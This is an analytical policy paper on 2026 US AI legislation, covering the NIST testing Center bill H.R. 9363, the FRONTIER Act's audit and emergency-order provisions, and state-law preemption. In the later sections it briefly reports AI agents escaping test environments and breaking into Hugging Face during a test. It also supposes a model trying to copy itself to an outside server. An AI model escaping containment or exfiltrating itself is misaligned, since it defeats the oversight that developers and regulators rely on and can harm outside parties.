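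The committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024. Because senators voted by voice, there is no record of who opposed it. The approved text included a disputed amendment from Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican. The amendment would have stopped federal agencies from encouraging companies to design AI systems to avoid unequal effects on racial and other protected groups. Democrats would presumably have wanted to remove it before a floor vote.

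In October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish the Center in law before the end of the year. The sponsors hoped to attach their bill to the annual defense bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reported that their bill was left out after a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, resisted it. A few senators can block such an addition because negotiators usually add another committee's bill only if that committee's leaders in both parties agree.

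The House Science Committee voted on H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026). Saxena dates the vote to July and counts eleven bills, but the committee's record lists ten. The eleventh may be the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to another committee.

The Great American AI Act draft seems to have collected older proposals, which then moved separately alongside several new ones, so Saxena's account of the draft being split into 11 bills is probably too simple. House members had introduced at least four of the ten Science Committee bills in 2025, well before the draft appeared. One of them, the CREATE AI Act, would make the National AI Research Resource permanent, and Lofgren said it had been "ready for the finish line" in the previous Congress.

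By December 2026 the defense bill was again an obvious bill to attach these measures to. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. Lau and colleagues described a campaign to add AI provisions to the final text, but these concerned chip exports to China.

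The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte still hoped to pass his package before the new Congress convenes on 3 January. The version it described would authorize $100 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2029, as the June draft would have.

### Why committees approved them

Companies have little reason to fight bills that require nothing of them. The history of Obernolte and Trahan's draft is a rough test of how much that matters. The draft combined the Center with duties for large developers and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the sponsors separated the Center from the duties, the Science Committee approved the Center within weeks, while in mid-September Obernolte was still hoping for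 a hearing on the duties. The test is imperfect because separating the bills also changed which committees handled them.

Congress is willing to burden AI companies when members have another reason to do so. Lau and colleagues reported that the Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill, even though the restrictions would reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

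Developers also have a positive reason to support the Center, because a statute would make their existing arrangements with it more likely to last. The two 2024 letters show that this support was genuine, but they did not overcome the resistance of a few senators.

Some of the industry cares more about getting a single national standard that would override state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The figure rests on the group's own assumptions, but it gives an idea of how much more the industry thinks is at stake in a national standard than in the charter of a small testing office.

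Committee jurisdiction explains more of the difference in speed. H.R. 9363 went only to the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act went to seven committees, and partly for that reason, PYMNTS (2026) described it as something of a placeholder until the next Congress.

But going through a single committee helps a bill only if the chair supports it. S. 3952, the new version of Cantwell and Young's bill, has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since February. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order dangerous systems shut down, is also waiting in one committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

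The committee chair's attitude fits the record better. Cantwell chaired the committee that approved her bill in 2024, and Manchin chaired the one that approved the Department of Energy AI Act. Brian Babin, who chairs House Science, co-sponsored H.R. 9363. Cruz, who helped keep the 2024 bill out of the defense bill, has chaired Senate Commerce since January 2025.

Local interests are a less convincing explanation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* names seven senators behind the 2024 bill. Four represented states with national laboratories: Cantwell, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Luján of New Mexico. Blackburn mentioned her state's Oak Ridge laboratory in explaining her support. The Senate also has a National Labs Caucus, an informal group that promotes the laboratories.

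But about 15 states have a national laboratory, and a random group of seven senators would include at least four from those states about one time in eight. The bills that offered the laboratories the most have also not advanced furthest. Manchin and Murkowski dropped the $2.4 billion a year from their bill before the energy committee approved it, and the 2025 version of the TEST AI Act has not had a vote. H.R. 9363, which went furthest in 2026, concerns an office at NIST.

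Members of both parties can also support the Center as a way to compete with China. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin compared American and Chinese investment in AI and said that H.R. 9363 would help the United States keep its lead. Opponents of binding rules also cite competition with China. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told the September broadband conference that this was the argument he heard against safety rules. Fear of China may therefore help voluntary bills both by giving members a reason to support them and by making binding rules harder to pass.

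Low cost probably matters less. Babin thought the Center might need more than the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed at the markup. The committee also approved the CREATE AI Act 29 to 0, although a federal task force had estimated in 2023 that the research resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Members can be generous with an authorization. A small figure mainly helps a bill avoid objections later, which seems to have been Babin's concern when he asked members to wait.

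Finally, members can vote for the Center without agreeing on what should follow. In the Senate committee's 2024 announcement, Cantwell praised the bill for codifying the safety institute, while Blackburn praised it for identifying regulatory barriers to AI. Senators can regard the Center as either preparation for binding rules or a substitute for them. This ambiguity makes a committee vote easier, but it leaves few members with a strong reason to push the bill further.

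### What kept them off the floor

The House can pass an uncontroversial bill in less than an hour by suspending its usual rules. This procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, prevents members from offering amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. A bill that a committee approved unanimously is a good candidate, but the House leadership still has to schedule it.

The Small Business AI Advancement Act, H.R. 3679, took 257 days to get from committee approval to House passage. The Science Committee approved it 35–0 on 11 June 2025, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. The House passed it by voice vote on 23 February 2026. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* called it one of the few AI measures to reach the floor in this Congress. At the same pace, H.R. 9363 would not pass the House until 9 March 2027, two months after it lapses.

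House leaders can move faster when they want to. On 16 September they held a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns the electricity costs of large data centers. It passed 417–3, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The act, H.R. 9340, was introduced at about the same time as H.R. 9363, since the House numbers bills in order of introduction. Voters worry more about rising electricity costs than about the legal status of a testing office.

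Senate Democrats then blocked that bill, which got 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 usually needed. Floor time is scarcer in the Senate because opponents can force the majority through several procedural steps. In November the Senate was occupied with another bill on data centers' energy use. It had voted 73–25 to take up that bill but still had amendments and a final vote ahead, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

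Suspicion of the word "safety" was another obstacle, at least in 2024, when the bill still used a name closely associated with the Biden administration. Lutnick's later complaints suggest that some Republicans thought the word meant more than protection from cyberattacks. But the 2026 version, which leaves the word out of the Center's name, is still in Cruz's committee. Some opponents may have attacked the name because they objected more broadly to a federal office that judges AI models.

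The link to limits on state laws has been a bigger obstacle in 2026. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. The draft would also have replaced California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models with federal rules.

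Because of this provision, some of the Center's supporters opposed the draft that would have written the Center into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation had lobbied in April for a larger budget for the Center. In June, it ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called overriding those laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call.

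On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter against the three-year freeze, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI bill had died that year after the White House opposed it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition to the draft among industry, civil society and labor groups. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

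Separating the bills kept the Center out of most of this dispute. H.R. 9363 would limit how states use information that companies give the Center, but it would leave state AI laws in force. The dispute over those laws shifted to the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presented this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

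Obernolte's plan to recombine the pieces for a December vote could undo that benefit. He may hope that popular measures such as the Center will win votes for the disputed ones, and a single bill would need only one place on the schedule. But by late November the two sponsors no longer agreed about state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one in force. Obernolte had not accepted her changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. A supporter who cares mainly about the Center would do better to ask for a vote on H.R. 9363 alone.

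### What a unanimous vote is worth

A skeptic could argue that these bills advanced because they changed little, since the Center already tests models without a statute. Members could approve H.R. 9363 to show voters concerned about AI that they had acted, without imposing a duty that companies would resent.

The June markup supports this reading. The committee considered eight amendments to H.R. 9363, including Obernolte's substitute text. It adopted four by voice vote, and the sponsors of the other four withdrew them. The withdrawn amendments included those that would have changed the bill most, on funding, expert hires and misalignment.

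The 29–0 vote also does little to distinguish this bill from the others that day, since none of the ten had more than one member against it. The committee's record and the matching list in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* show 30 amendments in all. The committee adopted 19 by voice vote and rejected two, both to an education bill, and members withdrew the other nine.

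Some of that agreement came from keeping disputed proposals out of the debate. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to amend a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use, but she said the Republican majority had threatened to pull the bill if she did, Roll Call reported. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Representative Zoe Lofgren welcomed the results but complained that Republicans had completely barred some Democratic proposals.

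The Republicans who kept the 2024 bill out of the defense bill evidently thought that codifying the institute would matter, so skeptics go too far if they say the bills would have no effect.

The skeptic has a stronger case that committee approval is weak evidence of support, because members give up almost nothing by voting for a bill in committee. Floor time and money are limited, so a decision to spend them on the Center would be better evidence. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's 2024 bill and then its successor, but House leaders scheduled neither for a floor vote. The low stakes may explain both the easy approvals and the lack of progress since. Few people oppose the Center strongly enough to defeat it in committee, but most of those with power over the schedule seem unwilling to give up something else for it.

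### What the election changes

When sponsors start again in committee in January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues.

The most useful change for the Center may be in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cantwell, the senior Democrat, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. If the chair's support matters as much as the record suggests, her bill should leave committee more easily than it could in 2026. The new majority will also have reasons to revise the bill. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects lawmakers to ask how the Center's mission has changed and how turnover in its leadership and staff has affected its independence. Hearings on these questions could build support for protections that H.R. 9363 lacks, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish findings.

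Democrats still cannot pass a law alone, because they will be four votes short of 60 in the Senate and well short of the votes needed to override a veto. A voluntary Center is one of the few AI measures that President Trump might sign, since his science adviser has said Congress should put it into law. That gives Democrats a reason to try to pass H.R. 9363 in December, while the Republicans who helped write it are still in the House majority. If Democrats waited until January, they could write a stronger charter, but Republicans would have less reason to treat that version as their own.

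More AI proposals will also compete for members' attention. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier model safety, but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. Sponsors could include the Center's charter in such a bill, which would need an organization to run the tests. The charter's passage would then depend again on the outcome of a dispute over duties and state laws.

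A broad bill would also have to pass through several committees. House Democrats have discussed a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In November, a bipartisan group of House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write and advance AI bills. One of its leaders, George Whitesides, amended H.R. 9363 in June. The caucus cannot schedule a vote, but its members could reintroduce H.R. 9363 by itself in January. The bill would probably go to the House Science Committee alone again, this time with almost two years to reach the floor.

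## Moving from voluntary to mandatory testing

Members of Congress who support the Center may soon have to decide whether its tests should stay voluntary, because several of them proposed mandatory duties for large AI developers in 2026.

### How voluntary testing could lead to a mandate

One argument for voluntary testing as a step toward mandatory testing is that it builds the staff and methods a mandate would need. A legislature that ordered every frontier developer to pass a safety test today would have to specify the test, and experts don't yet agree on one. A voluntary institute can hire testers, try methods on real models and drop the methods that don't work. A flawed test does fairly little harm at this stage, because no company needs to pass it to sell its product.

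Some of those methods then become accepted standards as other laboratories repeat the tests, developers run them internally, and NIST publishes a version that a contract or law can cite. By then most large developers are already paying for the tests, so a mandate would add little to their costs and would make their rivals pay for the tests too.

Someone with power over AI developers then has to insist on the tests. A government department can refuse to buy an untested model, and an insurer can charge more to cover one. A court deciding whether a company was careless can ask why it skipped a test that its competitors ran. A court can also fault a company for skipping a precaution that few competitors take. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although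 few tug companies supplied them. A legislature can go further and require every company to run the test.

This argument is more convincing about how a mandate could work than about why anyone would adopt one, because the existence of good tests does not give a buyer or a legislature a reason to require them.

### How it could prevent one

Critics fear that voluntary testing will replace a mandate. After an accident, an official who can point to an existing institute will find it easier to resist demands for a law. Companies have a reason to keep supplying the institute with models as long as a law seems likely. In a 2000 study, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions had fallen faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to expect stricter rules. The public benefited from the cuts, but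 a company that acts to avoid a law will do only enough to make one seem unnecessary.

The institute may also come to depend on the companies it tests, because it needs their models, their servers and often their technical help. A developer that dislikes a harsh finding can deliver its next model late or grant less access. Testers may gradually stop asking for what companies refuse, and then describe what remains as good practice. If Congress later wrote that practice into law, the mandate would require little more than companies had already agreed to.

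Losing access could strengthen the case for mandatory testing if the testers told Congress about it, since a refusal is good evidence that they need legal power. But they would have to be free to speak, and the Center largely stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026.

### The case for keeping tests voluntary

The White House and some Republicans in Congress think testing should stay voluntary permanently. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast also reported that a month earlier the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

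Opponents of mandatory testing argue that AI changes too quickly for it. By the time an agency finishes a rule, developers may have moved on to systems the rule does not fit, and companies will keep passing an outdated test because the law requires it. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so a mandate could protect the firms it was meant to control. They add that voluntary tests still give the government early warning, and that developers share more with a partner than with a regulator. Companies that cause harm already face lawsuits and criminal law. Delaying US developers could also help Chinese developers catch up.

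This is a good argument against writing immature methods into law, but it is weaker when the people at risk are not the company's customers. A hospital can refuse to buy an untested model, but the victims of a pathogen that someone made with a model's help have no such choice, and a lawsuit afterwards would do little to help them.

The administration has also departed from a purely voluntary system. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, without publishing a standard that the model had failed. A developer that wants to avoid compulsion might therefore prefer a statute that limits what officials can do.

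### How a NIST test became a condition of sale

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. In 1994 the Commerce Department issued Federal Information Processing Standard 140-1, which set requirements for the modules that federal agencies use to protect sensitive unclassified information. At first, agencies could accept a manufacturer's written statement that its product complied. NIST and a Canadian agency launched a validation program in 1995, and US agencies then had to switch to validated products. In 2002 Congress ended agencies' power to waive standards of this kind.

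To get a module validated, a manufacturer hires a private laboratory that NIST has accredited. The laboratory tests the module against published requirements and sends its report to the two governments, which review it and issue a certificate. In the program's early years, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the modules they tested, which manufacturers could correct before getting a certificate. That rate is a strong argument against relying on a company's own assurance.

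No law requires a company to have its module validated. Agencies that buy modules must choose validated ones, so NIST has never had to fine a manufacturer or order a product off the market. The Center could support a mandate in the same way without becoming a regulator.

But the case only partly supports the stepping-stone argument, because the government did not wait for validation to become popular before requiring it. Congress had already given the executive branch the power to set binding security standards for agencies, and the Commerce Department issued this one before the validation program existed. The Commerce Secretary still has that power, so a future Secretary could probably require agencies to use only AI systems that meet a NIST security standard, without H.R. 9363 or any other new law.

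The standard would have to be precise enough for a laboratory to apply. A tester can check whether a module encrypts a sample correctly, but no similar check can show that a model will never help an attacker. A purchasing rule would also leave out developers that don't sell to the government.

Updates would be a bigger problem for AI than they have been for encryption. A certificate covers a specific version of an encryption module. When a manufacturer fixes a flaw, an agency may have to choose between a certified version with a known weakness and a better one still waiting for approval, which can take more than a year. Frontier developers change their models far more often than manufacturers change encryption modules. A purchasing rule for AI would need a quick retest for small changes and permission to install urgent fixes before retesting.

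### Automatic braking

Car safety offers evidence for both arguments. In 2013, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by car insurers, began rating automatic emergency braking systems, which apply the brakes when a driver is about to hit something. In January 2016, safety advocates petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require them. Two months later, 20 carmakers promised to make them standard on nearly all new passenger vehicles by September 2022.

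NHTSA welcomed the promise as about three years faster than writing a rule. In January 2017 it denied the petition, and one of its reasons was what carmakers had agreed to do. This is a clear case of a voluntary program substituting for regulation.

In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule requiring automatic emergency braking, which the agency issued in 2024 and carmakers must meet by September 2029. All 20 carmakers had met the voluntary commitment by the end of 2023. A law was easier to pass because nearly every new car already had some form of the equipment. But a car could satisfy the voluntary commitment by slowing by 10 miles per hour in a single low-speed test, whereas the 2024 rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' trade association sued to overturn the rule.

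The voluntary program put basic systems into millions of cars years before a rule would have, but it probably also delayed the stronger requirement. Whether the earlier rollout justified the delay depends on how much harm the basic systems fail to prevent. In AI, some of the harms that worry testers are too large to accept for 13 years, the time between the petition and the rule's planned start.

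The insurers' institute could buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer, an advantage the Center lacks. Carmakers could not weaken its tests by refusing to cooperate, so it depended on them much less than the Center depends on frontier developers.

### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain has had one of the world's strongest government testing teams since 2023. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and ministers later said they would also give the testing institute a statutory basis. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no frontier AI bill.

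The British experience is therefore good evidence that testing capacity alone does not lead to mandatory testing, but weaker evidence that the institute prevented a mandate. Ministers also wanted to attract AI investment and reportedly delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration, so they might have made the same choice without an institute to cite.

Other governments legislated with less testing experience. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models while the EU was still building up the office that would enforce them. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws without a comparable state institute. Those laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state can require this without knowing how to test a model, but it needs the kind of staff Britain has to judge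 whether a plan is any good.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the stand-alone FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill keeps the draft's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places more duties on larger companies.

| Developer | Test of size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
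| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Large companies must also meet the duties of the smaller ones. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a developer must exceed both financial thresholds to reach a higher level. A company that spent $10 billion on AI and earned less than $50 million would have only the lightest duties, however dangerous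 its model. The government could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it as training became more efficient.

The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this model of licensed private verification and takes no corporate donations, welcomed the bill.

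The FRONTIER Act would make outside audits mandatory but leave the Center's pre-deployment evaluations voluntary, so companies would not have to give the government a model before release. The verifiers who conduct the audits would mainly assess how a company manages risk, though they could also test its models. Applicants for a verifier's license would have to explain which benchmarks and methods they planned to use.

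Verifiers would accept a company's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines mainly as the threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This standard is difficult to apply because tests can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not how much medical research would justify that danger. The bill would leave that judgment to the verifiers, which are private organizations that the developer chooses and pays, subject to rules on conflicts of interest.

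The government could revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky. But people harmed by such a model could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable because few organizations could insure themselves against a catastrophe, but it makes the government's supervision more important.

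That supervision might also start late. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the government licensed the first one that had room for a client. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If officials licensed the first such verifier six months after that, companies could wait until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. If the government never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. Such a mandate needs willing officials and qualified testers, which is the best argument for building capacity first.

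### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with new findings. The developer could request a hearing and challenge a final order in court. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

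According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. The clause would cover the President. It might have blocked the June directive against Fable 5 if the government's reason had been an imminent catastrophe. Officials could probably avoid the clause by citing an ordinary export or security concern, so a sponsor who wanted to prevent unexplained restrictions would need broader wording.

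### What the mandates leave for the Center

Under the June draft, the Center would have supervised the private auditors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), audits would have taken place every six months, and both the audits and the other transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill has no expiry date and does not mention the Center or NIST. It gives the licensing work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

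| Proposal | Are developers obliged to take part? | Who tests or audits | The Center's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | No | The Center | Tests models by agreement |
| June draft | Yes, if large | Licensed private auditors | Licenses auditors; also tests models by agreement |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, with duties that depend on size | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | None stated |
| Cantwell's October framework | Yes, for models under NIST's standards | Government and outside testers | None stated; NIST sets the standards |

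Moving the licensing to a new office would spare the Center the conflict between seeking voluntary access and supervising auditors. But the Commerce Department would then have two AI offices recruiting from the same small group of experts, and the new one would have far more power. The bill lets the new office charge large developers for registration but authorizes no other money for it.

The Center could still influence the mandatory system through its methods. The Under Secretary would have to consider existing methods and best practices when setting minimum requirements for verifiers. If the Commerce Secretary had published methods relevant to an emergency, the department would have to apply them before issuing a final order. The Center is the obvious office to write those methods and carry out the assessment. A sponsor could assign both tasks to the Center in one sentence, and also require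 verifiers to explain any departure from its published tests.

### Clauses in H.R. 9363 that help or get in the way

H.R. 9363 would deny the Center enforcement power, but another law could still make testing mandatory. The FRONTIER Act gives enforcement to the Secretary, the Attorney General and interested state attorneys general, while the Center could keep testing. The cryptography program separates testing from enforcement in a similar way.

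The ban on using companies' information to regulate them is a more serious obstacle. Suppose Congress had enacted both bills, and a developer in a voluntary test told the Center that its model had tried to copy itself to an outside server. The ban would probably stop the Secretary from using that disclosure to justify an emergency order, even though the Center is part of the Secretary's department. The Secretary could use a discovery that the Center's testers made themselves, or wait for the company's incident report, but lawyers should not have to work out which office learned a fact first during an emergency.

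Congress could keep the ban for ordinary regulation and make an exception for imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might then share a little less, but they would have less reason to object if the FRONTIER Act already required them to report the same incident within 72 hours.

The five-year expiry would force Congress to return to the subject, and members could then make participation mandatory. But it could also remove the Center's statutory basis just as its methods became necessary for a mandate. Automatic braking took 11 years to go from the insurers' first ratings to a federal rule. If the President signed H.R. 9363 in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031, only about two and a half years after the first verifiers' reports in the example above.

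The bill's optional study of the Center's authority could provide a more orderly route to mandatory testing. Congress could require the study, make it due in the third year, and ask which tests are reliable enough to mandate. Members would then have evidence before they decided whether to renew the law.

### Cantwell's move toward compulsory tests

In February 2026 Cantwell cosponsored S. 3952, which would have the Center develop voluntary standards. On 7 October she released a six-point framework that would require developers of frontier models to meet federal standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that NIST would write the standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report serious incidents.

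The framework is not a bill, and a committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement would be negotiated later and could include civil or criminal penalties. The aide suggested having national security experts test whether AI systems help with biological and nuclear weapons, and having outside testers check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The Center is a natural candidate for the weapons tests, but the framework does not assign them to it.

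Continuous testing would suit frequently changing products better than a single test before release, but it would cost much more, and the Center's present budget would not cover it. Companies now help write NIST's AI standards knowing that they can ignore them. If the standards became binding, companies would have more reason to weaken them, and the drafting meetings would start to resemble negotiations over regulation.

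The Center's published findings do not seem to have caused Cantwell's move, though it might look like the stepping-stone argument coming true within eight months. Her framework responds to concerns such as agents escaping secure test environments, which had happened several times that summer. When Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in July, she cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Public opinion already favored more action. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from earlier in 2026 in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

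Accidents and public concern seem to create the demand for a testing mandate, and existing testing capacity affects whether legislators can write a good one. Cantwell could propose standards and government testing partly because NIST already worked on both. If so, the Center is worth building even if it never persuades anyone to pass a mandate, because Congress may act quickly after a disaster and will have to use whatever testing methods are ready.

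### The FRONTIER Act's revision

The bill drew criticism both from people who wanted stronger rules and from people who wanted none. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation called it an improvement on the June draft but asked for changes. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, pressed for a markup in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, he also wanted the bill to include new language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. No markup seems to have followed.

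Trahan's November revision, which she might advance without Obernolte, would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI systems with little human involvement. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed in August, the Center would only request similar information from companies that volunteered for testing.

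Her outline would let states set stricter rules, so courts or officials would have to decide which rules count as stricter. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72, but from fewer companies. The bill could also lose support from technology companies because of this change.

Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Until she does, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the Center has regained a role. The version she and Obernolte introduced in July remains the formal bill, and it will lapse in January with the others.
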